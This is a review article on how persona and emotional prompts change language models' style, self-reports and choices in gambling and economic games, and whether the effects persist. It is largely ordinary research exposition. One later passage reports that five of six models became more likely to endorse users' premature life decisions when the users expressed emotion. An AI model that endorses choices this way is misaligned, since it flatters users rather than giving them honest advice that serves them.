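# How persona and emotional prompting shape language model outputs, and when the effects persist

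## What persona and emotional prompts are, and how their effects are measured

A persona prompt is text that assigns a language model an identity, such as a job, a character, a stakeholder in a dispute or a set of personality traits. An emotional prompt is text that assigns the model an emotion, leads it to imagine an emotional scene, or addresses it in emotional language. Developers use both to set the manner of chatbots, tutors and game characters. Social scientists use them because a model that answers as a libertarian or a frightened investor might stand in for a person in a cheap trial run of an experiment. Both groups often assume that the prompt changes more than the model's wording, but this needs to be tested. A model that describes itself as afraid may still accept a gamble, or may turn one down at first but accept one fifty gambles later.

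### Why a role or a mood changes what comes next

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step. A chat system formats the conversation as a script that begins with the system prompt, which the developer writes and the user usually does not see. The user's message follows, and the model continues the script by generating the assistant's reply. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes this as role-play, because the most plausible continuation is a reply that fits the character described in the system prompt. If the prompt describes an angry person, angry sentences become more probable, and perhaps angry decisions too, because angry characters behave that way in the novels,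 interviews and forum threads in the training data.

Developers then train chat models further so that their replies are helpful and polite. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that this training refines one character, the Assistant, and leaves the basic mechanism in place, though they are unsure how complete that account is. If they are right, a persona prompt has to work against a default character, which differs between developers. That would be one reason two models react differently to the same prompt.

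### The kinds of prompt

Researchers have used four kinds of emotional prompt, and results from one kind need not carry over to another.

The most direct way to prompt for an emotion is to assign the model an emotional state, for example, "You are furious. Now pick one of these two envelopes." *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) uses this method and sets the strength of the emotion by adding descriptive words to the prompt.

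A prompt can also ask the model to imagine a scene, such as "Describe finding your bicycle stolen for the third time this month." The model's description then stays in the conversation when the real task begins. Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, told their models not to name the emotion in the scene. This rules out the simplest explanation of any later effect, that the model reacted to the word "anger".

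In an appeal, the user presses the model for a good answer without assigning it an emotion, as in "Please get this right, my job depends on it." *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) made this kind of prompt well known.

The last kind of prompt expresses the user's own emotion without asking for extra effort, as in "I am so fed up with this homework. What is 15% of 80?" Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put such emotional statements before ordinary test questions.

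Personas differ in what they describe. An expert role ("You are a tax lawyer with twenty years of practice") describes competence, so the natural test is whether it improves the answers. A personality persona describes a disposition. Many studies base theirs on the Big Five, psychology's standard set of traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Others use a single line, such as "You only care about your own payoff" from *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023). A stakeholder role describes a position in a conflict. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) casts four copies of a model as an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen.

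The categories overlap, since a "ruthless factory owner" has both a trait and a stake. How directly the description points to an action also matters. When the task is to divide money, "You only care about your own payoff" practically dictates the answer, while "You are agreeable" leaves the model to infer what an agreeable person would do.

### Origins in 2023

Three lines of work began between January and July 2023, on models that are now several generations old. In January, Horton and colleagues released the first version of a paper that proposed treating language models as simulated economic subjects, or "Homo silicus", by analogy with the Homo economicus of economic theory. They gave models one-sentence personas and had them play dictator games, in which one player alone decides how to split money between two. That draft used GPT-3, and in their 2026 revision they call its results woefully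 out of date. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, first posted in May 2023, Phelps and Russell (2024) applied the idea to GPT-3.5, using altruistic, cooperative, competitive and selfish personas. They also point out that persona prompts made no difference to the older versions of GPT-3 in the original work. In July, Li and colleagues tested emotional appeals by adding eleven sentences, such as "This is very important to my career", to the prompts of six models. They reported relative gains of 8% and 115% on two collections of tasks.

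In *Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias* (April 2023), Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) to write about 100 words on something that made it feel sad and anxious, something that made it feel happy and relaxed, or, as a neutral condition, a fact it knew. They kept three texts of each kind and added them to the start of three separate tests. On a 21-item anxiety questionnaire scored from 1 to 4, the model averaged 2.53 after the anxious texts, 2.03 after the neutral ones and 1.77 after the happy ones.

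The model next played 200 games of a two-armed bandit after each text. In each game, the player has ten pulls to discover the average payouts of two slot machines. Coda-Forno and colleagues fitted a regression that split the model's choices into exploitation (taking the machine that looks better so far), random exploration (choosing more haphazardly when the payouts are uncertain) and directed exploration (deliberately trying the less known machine). After the anxious texts, the model exploited less, explored more in both ways and won less than after the happy texts. It also gave more biased answers after the anxious texts on a set of questions that measures social biases such as racism and ageism.

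### Five outcomes

Studies in this field measure five different things, which are easy to confuse. Suppose a model with the prompt "You are afraid" manages a small portfolio. Self-report is the model's description of its own feelings or traits, usually given on a questionnaire. Style is the tone and wording of its messages. Choice is the option it picks, such as bonds over shares. Accuracy is whether it is correct on questions that have a right answer, such as the yield on a bond. The task result is the final outcome, here the value of the portfolio at the end of the year. The prompt could change the first three without changing the portfolio's final value, if bonds and shares happened to have the same return.

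*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) compares emotional prompts with activation steering, a technique that changes a model's behaviour without changing the prompt, by adding a vector to the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes for each token). To build a vector for anger, for example, a researcher can run the model on angry and non-angry texts, average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. If h is the activation at some layer and v is the vector, steering replaces h with h + βv/‖v‖. Dividing by the length ‖v‖ keeps only the direction of v, and β sets the strength of the steering.

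In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, one such vector produced the intended emotion in 72.7% of free-text answers, which included invented memories and interpretations of ambiguous situations. When the same steered model had to pick its current emotion from a list, it picked the intended one only 1.7% of the time. Prompts produced the intended emotion 100% of the time on the list and in 75% to 87% of free-text answers. Testing the vector with the list alone would therefore have suggested that it did nothing. Questionnaires can also overstate an effect. For personality traits, some fine-tuned versions of the model did well on a questionnaire but poorly in tests built around concrete situations.

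Similarly, in the bandit game, the anxious texts raised GPT-3.5's questionnaire score by half a point over the neutral texts, a large change. Yet Coda-Forno and colleagues found no significant difference in winnings between those two conditions. Winnings were higher with the happy texts than with either, so the evidence that anxiety "hurt" performance comes from comparing the anxious texts with the happy ones.

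### Manipulation checks and neutral controls

If a model gambles the same way after a sad prompt, sadness may not affect its gambling, or the prompt may not have produced anything resembling sadness. A manipulation check separately tests whether the prompt produced the intended state or role. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, a meta-analysis of experiments on people's moral judgments, calls such checks essential for ruling out a failed manipulation when a study finds no effect.

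Ho and colleagues checked their emotional prompts by having the model rate its state after each imagined scene for valence (from unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (from calm to activated). They did 40 runs per emotion in each of six small models. In Qwen3-4B, the anger ratings were separate from the sadness ratings. In Gemma3-4B and Phi-4-Mini, the two overlapped, so an apparent anger effect in either model could have been a sadness effect. Ho and colleagues left both models out of their main experiment.

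Manipulation checks have weaknesses too. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* warns that a check on human subjects may show only that they correctly recalled an emotional event, not that they entered the emotional state. This concern is stronger for language models, because a model with "You are angry" in its context can tick "angry" on a questionnaire by doing little more than copying.

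Another problem, raised by Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018) in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*, is that the check can alter what follows it. In one experiment they cite, sorrow lowered people's ratings of their lives as a whole, but the effect disappeared if the experimenters first asked them how they felt. The same can happen with a language model, because the questionnaire and its answers become part of the text that the model continues. Researchers can easily avoid this by running the check and the task in separate conversations, since a model carries no memory from one run to the next unless they supply it. This amounts to the pilot testing that Hauser and colleagues suggest as an alternative for human studies.

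The choice of neutral control can also change the measured size of an effect. GPT-3.5 scored 2.20 on the anxiety questionnaire with no preceding text and 2.03 after writing about a fact, so the anxious texts raised its score by 0.33 against the first baseline and by 0.50 against the second. The second is the better baseline because it also has the model write a passage of about the same length. Zhao and colleagues compared a question preceded by an emotional sentence with the bare question, which cannot separate the effect of the emotion from the effect of adding a sentence. Manoranjan and Gaikwad removed the persona descriptions in their control condition but kept labels such as "Industrialist" and "Activist", so their comparison measures only what the descriptions add to the labels.

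Models also behave differently without a persona. In the dictator games that Horton and colleagues ran, Llama-3-70B leaned towards selfish splits by default, while GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and DeepSeek leaned towards the largest total payoff. A selfish persona therefore has less room to change Llama's behaviour.

### Effect sizes

An effect size measures how large a difference is, not how sure one can be that it exists. With thousands of runs, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

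In an invented dictator game, a model can give away part of $10. In five runs with a neutral prompt it gives $3, $4, $5, $4 and $4, an average of $4. In five runs with a selfish persona it gives $2, $3, $3, $3 and $4, an average of $3. One way to report the persona's effect is in percentage points. The share of runs with a gift of $4 or more falls from 80% to 20%, a drop of 60 points. Another is Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by the standard deviation. In each group the squared distances from the mean add up to 2. Dividing by 4 (one less than the number of runs) gives a variance of 0.5, whose square root is 0.71, so d is 1 divided by 0.71, or about 1.4. A third is the share of variance explained by the prompt. The squared distances from the overall average of $3.50 add up to 6.5, and the difference between the two groups accounts for 2.5 of that, or 38%.

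The convention in human studies that a d of 0.8 is large does not transfer well to language models. Repeated runs of one model often vary far less than different people do, and a small standard deviation inflates d. When Horton and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the fairness of price rises, about half of the combinations of persona and price produced the same answer in all 100 runs. The standard deviation for those combinations is zero, so d is undefined. For models, it is usually safer to compare raw differences in dollars or percentage points.

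### Expected value as a yardstick

Expected value provides a benchmark for decisions about gambles that doesn't depend on emotion. A gamble's expected value is its average payoff, calculated by multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding the products. Tak and colleagues give the example of a choice between a sure $5 and a 10% chance of $100. The gamble is worth 0.10 × $100 = $10 on average, so its expected-value difference from the sure payment is +$5. A player who cares only about the average payoff takes the gamble whenever this difference is positive.

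Tak and colleagues vary the amounts and probabilities, record how often the model gambles at each difference, and fit an S-shaped curve to the results:

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^−(τ·ΔEV + b))

Here ΔEV is the expected-value difference, τ measures how strongly the model responds to it, and b shifts the curve sideways. An emotional prompt could make the model more cautious or less responsive to the amounts, and a count of gambles would not distinguish the two. With τ = 2 and b = −6, the model is cautious but responsive to the amounts. It is indifferent when the gamble has a $3 advantage and gambles 98% of the time when the advantage is $5. With τ = 0.2 and b = −0.6, the point of indifference is still $3, but the model gambles only 60% of the time at $5 because it has largely stopped responding to the amounts.

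### Three senses of "persist"

A claim that the effect of a prompt persists can mean three things, each of which needs its own experiment.

Persistence can mean that the effect lasts across repeated decisions. Ho and colleagues test this with the Iowa Gambling Task, in which the player draws 100 cards from four decks and learns from gains and losses which decks pay in the long run. They present the emotional scene before the first card and check whether it still influences choices after the player has received a lot of feedback. Drift is the gradual weakening or replacement of the assigned persona or goal. Shanahan and colleagues explain that drift should be expected because the opening description is short and later text extends or overwrites it as the conversation grows. The survey *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that characters tend to break down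 over many turns, changes of scene and simulated decisions.

Persistence can also mean that the effect carries across tasks. For example, a persona that makes a model stingy in a dictator game might also make it bargain hard over a salary. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested this kind of persistence by placing the same anxious texts before a questionnaire, a game and a test of bias. Each test began with a fresh copy of the text, so they did not measure how long the effect lasts.

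Finally, persistence can mean that the effect survives a competing objective, which is anything in the task that pulls against the prompt, such as a stated goal, a payoff, a correct answer or another instruction. In one scenario by Manoranjan and Gaikwad, polluting production earns seven times its normal profit and clean production is impossible. In one version of the experiment, every agent sees the full table of payoffs, so a model playing the activist can see how much profit it gives up by staying in character. The game lasts only one round, so a persona that prevails in it could still fade over a longer game.

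## Emotional prompts and one-off choices about risk

A one-off choice between a sure sum and a gamble is the simplest test of whether an emotional prompt changes what a model does as well as how it sounds. The prompt states the odds, there is no other player, and the model gets no feedback that could erase the emotion's effect. Psychologists have run such experiments on people for decades, so the model's choices can be compared with the human pattern.

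### Fear and anger in people

Fear and anger are both unpleasant and intense, but they seem to have opposite effects on risk-taking. *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All* summarises the usual explanation, from the psychologists Lerner and Keltner. Frightened people avoid risks because they feel uncertain and not in control, while angry people accept risks because they feel certain and in control. *Fear and anger have opposite effects on risk seeking* (Habib, Cassotti and colleagues, 2015) used pictures of fearful and angry faces and found these opposite effects in choices about gains.

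Results in humans vary a good deal, though. *Fear, Anger, and Risk Preference Reversals* (She, Eimontaite and colleagues, 2017) describes earlier findings on risky choice as contradictory, and the meta-analyses that Tak and colleagues cite also report differences between tasks. The human research gives a likely direction for each emotion's effect, but no single effect size that a model should match.

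### Testing for consistent preferences

Tak and colleagues began their January 2026 study by testing models against four axioms of rational choice from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, to check whether the models had stable preferences that a prompt evoking fear could change. A model that picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea, for example, has no stable preference among the three drinks.

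Completeness requires a definite choice between any two options. The test includes each question twice, with the options swapped, and a changed answer counts as a failure. Transitivity rules out circular preferences like those in the drinks example. Continuity requires a single switching point. If the model chooses between a sure $20 and a lottery that pays $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise, it should switch to the lottery only once as p rises from 0 to 100%. Independence means that mixing the same extra lottery into both options should not reverse the choice. A player who prefers $30 to $20 should also prefer a 67% chance of $30 to a 67% chance of $20, if both pay $10 otherwise.

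Models complied more often in reasoning mode than without it. Emotional prompts and activation steering both lowered the scores a little, with larger drops at higher strengths. The continuity and independence prompts told the model to maximise its money, so those two scores partly measure how well a model follows that instruction. The later gambles did not include the instruction. Because models without reasoning often failed even these basic tests, the main results come from Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025, in reasoning mode. Tak and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo3-7B and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

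### A sure sum or a gamble

The choice model from the previous section, P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^−(τ·ΔEV + b)), can represent fear as a change in b. The earlier offer, a sure $5 against a 10% chance of $100, has ΔEV = +$5. For a neutral player with τ = 1 and b = 0, τ·ΔEV + b is 5, and the player gambles 99.3% of the time. If fear lowers b to −10 and τ stays the same, the sum becomes −5, and the player gambles 0.7% of the time. The point of indifference, −b/τ, moves from $0 to $10, so this player wants a gamble to be worth $10 more than the sure sum. An "angry" player with b = +10 gambles 99.3% of the time even when the gamble is worth $5 less than the sure sum. These values are illustrative and don't come from a fitted model.

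In the experiment, the sure sum was $10, $20, $50 or $100, the chance of winning ranged from 30% to 70%, and the gamble's expected value ranged from 15% below the sure sum to 15% above it. Without an emotional prompt, Qwen3-4B switched sharply from refusing to gambling as the gamble's expected value rose above the sure sum. With a fear prompt, it almost never gambled anywhere in the range. With an anger prompt, it gambled more, even when the gamble was worth less than the sure sum, and it responded less to the amounts.

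The fear prompt drastically changed a model that otherwise follows expected value, but a fairly cautious person could also decline every gamble in this experiment. Suppose a player values x dollars at x^0.7, so that each extra dollar counts for a little less. One of the best offers is a 70% chance of $164 against a sure $100. To this player the gamble is worth 0.7 × 164^0.7 = 24.9 and the sure sum 100^0.7 = 25.1, so the player declines it, along with every other gamble in the set. The range of gambles is also too narrow to show whether fear moved the point of indifference far to the right (a very negative b) or stopped the model from responding to the money at all (τ near zero). Offering gambles worth two or five times the sure sum would settle that.

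### Losses

A second task shows the size of the fear prompt's effect more clearly. The model could accept or reject a coin flip with a possible gain and a possible loss of $5 to $14 each. Psychologists describe the weight of losses relative to gains with a number λ, where λ = 2 means that losing $10 hurts as much as winning $20 pleases. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) cites a classic human estimate of about 2.25 and a recent meta-analysis estimate of 1.96.

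Neutral Qwen3-4B had a λ of about 1, so it weighed gains and losses about equally. After the fear prompt, it rejected every coin-flip, including the chance to win $14 or lose $5. If loss aversion alone explains that refusal, λ must be above 14/5 = 2.8, which is higher than both human estimates. Tak and colleagues could not fit a value because a model that always refuses has no point of indifference. Steering the model towards fear raised λ gradually, from about 1 to about 1.5.

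### Milder wording and activation steering

Asking for less fear may not correct an exaggerated effect. Tak and colleagues varied the wording in steps from "very low" to "very high", and even mild fear could still bring gambling close to zero. In earlier work on the same methods, Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that words such as "slightly" reliably scaled the emotional tone of a model's text but did not change which words it produced in completion and recall tasks. Milder wording seems to affect a model's style more than its choices.

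Activation steering allowed finer control. As the steering strength rose, the exponent in the value function (the 0.7 in the example above) fell smoothly from about 0.95 to about 0.8. The steered model took fewer gambles overall, but still took more of them as they got better. Steering too strongly also made the model less responsive to expected value. The effects of steering were smaller than those of prompts and less reliable across tasks and models, and in Olmo3-7B the prompts gave cleaner results on this measure. Changing a model's choices may simply require stronger steering than changing its descriptions. In *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026), an emotion vector at a strength of 0.05 changed how a one-billion-parameter model described things, but it took a strength of 0.20 to change the model's choices in a simplified Iowa Gambling Task.

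Tak and colleagues also estimated how much weight the model gives to each stated probability, using the formula

w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α)

With α = β = 1, w(p) equals p and the player takes the odds at face value. With α = 1 and β = 3 (again illustrative), the player treats a 50% chance as 0.5³ = 12.5%. Neutral Qwen3-4B took the odds nearly at face value. The fear prompt made it act as though even good odds were poor, while steering mainly reduced the weight it gave to small and moderate probabilities.

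This curve summarises choices, so it does not show that the model misjudges the odds. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* separates choices from probability estimates in GPT models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. Cues irrelevant to the payoffs changed the models' investment recommendations, while their probability estimates stayed close to correct.

### Unknown odds

People usually prefer a gamble with known odds to one with unknown odds, which is called ambiguity aversion. Research on people suggests that sadness weakens it. Tak and colleagues offered a choice between two urns, one with equal numbers of red and black balls and one with an unknown mix. Drawing a red ball won the same prize from either urn.

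In the neutral condition, Qwen3-4B strongly preferred the urn with known odds. The sadness prompt slightly strengthened that preference, whereas sadness weakens it in people. Steering the model towards sadness did weaken it, especially when the prize was large. Results for other models were less clear. Qwen3-8B's choices were erratic, and the version of Olmo3-7B without reasoning seemed to have no preference between the urns only because its choices mostly followed the order of the options.

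The strong baseline preference for the known urn may reflect only a weak aversion to ambiguity. If a player has no reason to expect more red than black in the unknown urn, both urns have the same expected value, so even a slight preference for the known one would produce the same choice every time. Raising the prize on the unknown urn until the model switches would measure how much expected value it will give up to avoid ambiguity.

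### Prices, delays and judgments of other people

For some decisions, the neutral model was already so unlike people that an emotional shift is hard to interpret. People normally ask more to sell something they own than they would pay to buy it. Qwen3-4B did the reverse, asking an average of $5.17 to sell small items such as a mug and offering $7.89 to buy them. The disgust prompt lowered both prices, to $3.18 and $4.82, as disgust does in people. The sadness prompt also lowered both, to $4.45 and $7.44, whereas sad people offer more when they buy. When choosing between less money now and more later, Qwen3-4B needed less compensation for longer waits, which makes little sense. Qwen3-8B behaved more normally.

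The study's other tasks concern judgments and choices about other people. These are the results for Qwen3-4B in reasoning mode:

| Task | Pattern in human studies | Pattern in Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Judging an accusation with balanced evidence | Anger increases reliance on stereotypes, sadness reduces it | No reliable effect of either emotion |
| Rating a policy with a sad or an angry rationale | Careful thinkers prefer the rationale that matches their emotion | More support under sadness than anger, with little matching |
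| Condemning immoral acts | Disgust increases condemnation, though researchers dispute the size | Disgust increases condemnation |
| Punishing negligence | Anger increases punishment | Anger increases punishment |
| Rejecting an unfair split, which leaves both sides with nothing | Sadness and disgust increase rejection | Sadness and disgust increase rejection |
| Giving money away | Sadness increases giving | Sadness increases giving |
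| Setting welfare assistance | Sadness increases aid, anger reduces it | No consistent effect of prompts, while steering towards either emotion increases aid |

To combine the domains, Tak and colleagues used Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d corrected for small samples, and counted every shift in the human direction as positive. By that measure, prompts matched people better than steering did. But a fear prompt can score well by eliminating gambling altogether, as the paper warns, so the score should not be read as a measure of realism.

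### Why reasoning increases both rationality and sensitivity

Without reasoning mode, the amount of money offered often had little effect on the models' choices in the gambling task. Their choice curves were nearly flat, so they were hardly more likely to choose an offer well above the sure sum than one well below it. With reasoning on, the models computed the expected value and mostly acted on it. Emotional prompts then also shifted their choices more consistently in the direction seen in humans.

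These findings are compatible, because a model that writes out its reasoning can use whatever the prompt supplies. It can multiply $164 by 0.7, and it can also write that a frightened person would prefer the safe option, then choose that option. A further test with activation steering suggests that much of the effect comes through the written reasoning. When Tak and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B only while it was reasoning, not while it gave its final answer, its choices shifted about as much as when they steered it throughout.

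Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, also with steering, in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*. They gave 23 small models game-theory scenarios and measured how far each answer moved, as a share of the possible range. In 18 of the 23 models, the answers moved further when the model reasoned in writing.

In Qwen3-4B, emotion vectors moved the answers by 23.9% of the range with written reasoning and 15.8% without. A random vector with no emotional content, used as a control, moved them by 24.5% and 16.2%. Written reasoning therefore seems to amplify any disturbance, perhaps because a long chain of text gives a small change more chances to alter the outcome. Lin and colleagues also measured movement in the direction that human studies predict. For the emotion vectors, this was only 1.4% of the range with reasoning and 1.8% without, so reasoning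 did not strengthen the human-like part of the effect.

That result weakens the general claim about steering, but it does not explain the prompt results, because a random disturbance would not make fear prompts reduce gambling and anger prompts increase it. The equivalent control for a prompt would be an irrelevant instruction of the same length, such as telling the model to pretend to be left-handed.

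### Acting afraid or preferring safety

Given a fear prompt, the model may infer that the user wants to see fear and choose the option that looks frightened, without any change in its preferences. The prompts encourage this inference by telling the model to pretend to feel the emotion. In one example, Qwen3-8B had to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. It started from the premise that the user "wants me to pretend to be a human experiencing fear", discussed what a scared person would do and took the $100. Under steering, its reasoning became panicky and confused and did not mention pretending. Tak and colleagues call the prompted reasoning "thinking about emotion" and the steered reasoning "emotional thinking".

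In another example, Qwen3-4B had to choose between saving one life for certain and a gamble with a 25% chance of saving five lives and a 75% chance of saving three. The gamble saves at least three lives, so even the most cautious person should take it. With the fear prompt, the model correctly calculated an average of 3.5 lives, wrote that its answer should reflect the fear, and chose to save one. Risk aversion cannot explain that choice. The model seems to have matched "afraid" with "for sure". The sadness result with the urns may have a similar origin, since the model's choices fit the common-sense theory that sad people play safe, while the human data suggest the opposite.

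However, written reasoning is imperfect evidence. In a neutral trial where Qwen3-8B had to choose between $20 and $30, its reasoning concluded "Indifferent", but it then answered $30.

Older results also complicate the idea that models just do what the user seems to want. In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) directly told GPT-4 to be risk-averse or risk-seeking. Its choices barely changed for gains and sometimes changed in the wrong direction for losses. A single worked example of the desired behaviour was effective. GPT-4 may have been inclined to comply but unable to turn an economic term into a consistent set of prices, the kind of step that reasoning mode makes easier.

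*Risk and prosocial behavioural cues elicit human-like response patterns from AI chatbots* reports an experiment that asked ChatGPT to imagine meeting a snake in the backyard, then to make investment decisions. GPT-4 took significantly less risk than in the control condition. Nobody had told it to act afraid, so role-play is a less likely explanation, although the model could still have guessed the purpose of the experiment.

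Three experiments could separate compliance from a change in preference. The first is to keep improving the gamble. A model that prefers safety should take the gamble once the prize is large enough, while a model that is only displaying fear has little reason to switch. The second is to offer many choices like the rescue problem, where the option that sounds safe is worse in every outcome. A model with a real preference for safety should reject that option. The third is to make the source of the emotion less obvious. Tak and colleagues point out that emotions affect people's decisions more when people do not notice the emotion's source. If a model is following a perceived request, hiding the request should weaken the effect.

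### Larger and newer models

The neutral result extends beyond small models. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people choices based on three pairs of gambles. The choices of the leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of a player who maximises expected value. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1. It was 0.14 for people, partly because the gambles were of a kind that leads people to depart from expected value. Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning is the main cause of the difference between reasoning and conversational models.

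In October 2026, Marks and Vollberg reported that GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and two other models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when its expected value was higher than the alternative's and at most 10% of the time when it was lower. GPT-4o mini took the gamble more than half the time even when its expected value was lower. Hartley, Hamill and colleagues, in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, likewise found that most of their models were risk-neutral. By contrast, *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) found that ChatGPT-4o and o1-mini were both more risk-averse than the human respondents.

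Marks and Vollberg also asked their models how each win or loss would feel. When the models rated outcomes one at a time, they generally gave wins stronger ratings than equal losses, but their choices showed little of this asymmetry. The ratings did not reliably predict the choices better than the amounts of money did. A model's reports about its feelings can therefore be a poor guide to how it gambles, even when no prompt has assigned it an emotion.

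Neither Ge and colleagues nor Marks and Vollberg used emotional prompts, so their results cannot show whether GPT-5.2 would stop gambling if told to be afraid. Tak and colleagues tested a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, but it has no reasoning mode. The nearest evidence from current commercial models is about how a user's emotions affect the advice a model gives. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) includes the case of a 29-year-old office worker who plans to quit and write full time based on about 500 followers and $75 a month. With the facts held constant, adding emotional expression made five of six models more likely to endorse such premature decisions, while Claude Opus showed no significant change.

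## Emotional prompts and choices that affect other people

The gambles in the previous section risked only the player's own money. When a choice also affects someone else, an emotional prompt can change how a model treats that person. This matters for any system that negotiates or handles complaints. Much of the evidence comes from four games that economists use to study people.

### Four games

In the dictator game, one player alone decides how to split a sum of money with another. A player who cares only about money keeps it all, so the size of the gift measures generosity.

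In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps the rest, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who rejects $2 out of $10 therefore gives up $2 to deny the proposer $8.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, each earns $3 if both cooperate and $2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns $4 and the cooperator earns $1. Each player earns $1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

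The third-party punishment game adds an observer with no stake in the division. Suppose one player takes 20 of 30 points and leaves 10 for another. The observer has 10 points and can give up 4 of them to reduce the first player's 20 points to zero. The victim gets nothing back, so an observer who cares only about points never punishes.

### Assigned emotions in older models

*EAI*, a NeurIPS 2024 paper by Mozikov, Severin and colleagues, was an early and broad test of emotional prompts in such games. It used models that are now several generations old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2. The system prompt assigned anger, sadness, happiness, disgust or fear. Depending on the version, it gave no cause for the emotion, attributed it to the other player, or attributed it to something outside the game. The prompt also told the model that the emotion could affect its choices,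 which comes close to asking for an effect.

Mozikov and colleagues report the most detailed figures for GPT-3.5, here as averages over five runs:

| Assigned emotion | Share given as dictator | Share offered as proposer | Offers accepted as responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 33% | 32% |
| Anger | 22% | 18% | 0.1% |
| Disgust | 27% | 28% | 5% |
| Fear | 32% | 37% | 24% |
| Happiness | 40% | 37% | 62% |
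| Sadness | 34% | 37% | 15% |

Anger had the largest effect in all three roles. As a responder, the angry model rejected nearly every offer, including those that would have given it 80% of the money. A responder who wants to punish greed has no reason to reject such offers. The model may have matched the word "angry" with the word "reject" and ignored the amounts, as may also have happened with the fear prompt that stopped Qwen3-4B from gambling at all.

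Anger prompts changed most models' choices in the same direction. In English, they led all 11 models to accept fewer offers and 9 of the 11 to give less in the dictator game. In the human studies that Mozikov and colleagues use for comparison, angry people also rejected more offers, but they gave more in the dictator game.

The cause of the emotion mattered too. When prompted to be angry, GPT-4o gave and offered less if the anger had no stated cause or was caused by the other player, but more if the cause lay outside the game. Disgust lowered its gifts and offers only when the other player was the cause. Mozikov and colleagues cite an experiment in which people likewise made lower ultimatum offers when disgusted by their opponent, but not when disgusted by something else.

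In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, anger and fear led to more defection, especially in larger models, and happiness led to more cooperation. Human experiments show the same pattern. The models were instructed to aim for the highest possible score, so the emotions had some effect despite a stated goal. GPT-4 earned the most overall and reacted least to the emotions. However, the models had to name their current feeling after each round, and their answer was added to the next prompt. The results of later rounds therefore reflect both the assigned emotion and the feelings the models reported.

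Mozikov and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 responded to emotions most like a person, but this result is fragile. The comparison records only whether a share went up or down, however small the change. The summary figures for GPT-3.5 match the first of its five runs, in which fear and sadness both raised dictator gifts, as they do in people. Sadness raised them by 0.3 percentage points. Both emotions lowered the gifts in each of the other four runs.

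The human pattern is also uncertain. Mozikov and colleagues assume that disgust makes people accept more offers in the ultimatum game, while Tak and colleagues assume that it makes them reject more. A model that rejects more offers when prompted with disgust would resemble people in one paper and differ from them in the other. Tak and colleagues suggest that their own models matched people well in this game because it is so widely studied. The training data probably describe how emotions affect people's choices in it, so a model could reproduce those effects from memory.

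### Emotions on the other player's face

An emotional cue can also come from the opponent. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) had models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted opponents. After each round, the model saw an uncaptioned picture of the opponent's face. Cooperative opponents looked joyful after mutual cooperation and regretful after exploiting the model. Competitive opponents looked joyful after exploiting the model and regretful after mutual cooperation, as if they had missed a chance.

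In an analysis that pooled Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and human players from an earlier study, cooperation averaged 54.6% with the cooperative faces and 43.6% with the competitive ones. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, the faces made no overall difference, though Gemini 3 on its own showed a small effect. These newer models mostly responded to what the opponent did, cooperating in 91% of rounds with a generous opponent and in 18% with an exploitative one. De Melo and colleagues think newer models still use facial expressions, but mainly when stronger cues conflict, such as when an opponent with a bad reputation behaves generously.

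The procedure may explain part of the difference between generations. The newer models had to explain every decision. The older ones were not asked for explanations in the main runs, because asking can change how a model behaves. The experiment assigned no emotion to the models themselves, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 would defect if a prompt told it to be angry.

### Paying to punish unfairness

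In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the emotion. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, tested whether a model's own reaction to unfairness guides what it does. Each model played the observer in 60 rounds of the third-party punishment game, one for each combination of six splits of 30 points, from 15:15 to 20:10, and ten amounts the observer had to give up to punish, from 0 to 9 of its 10 points.

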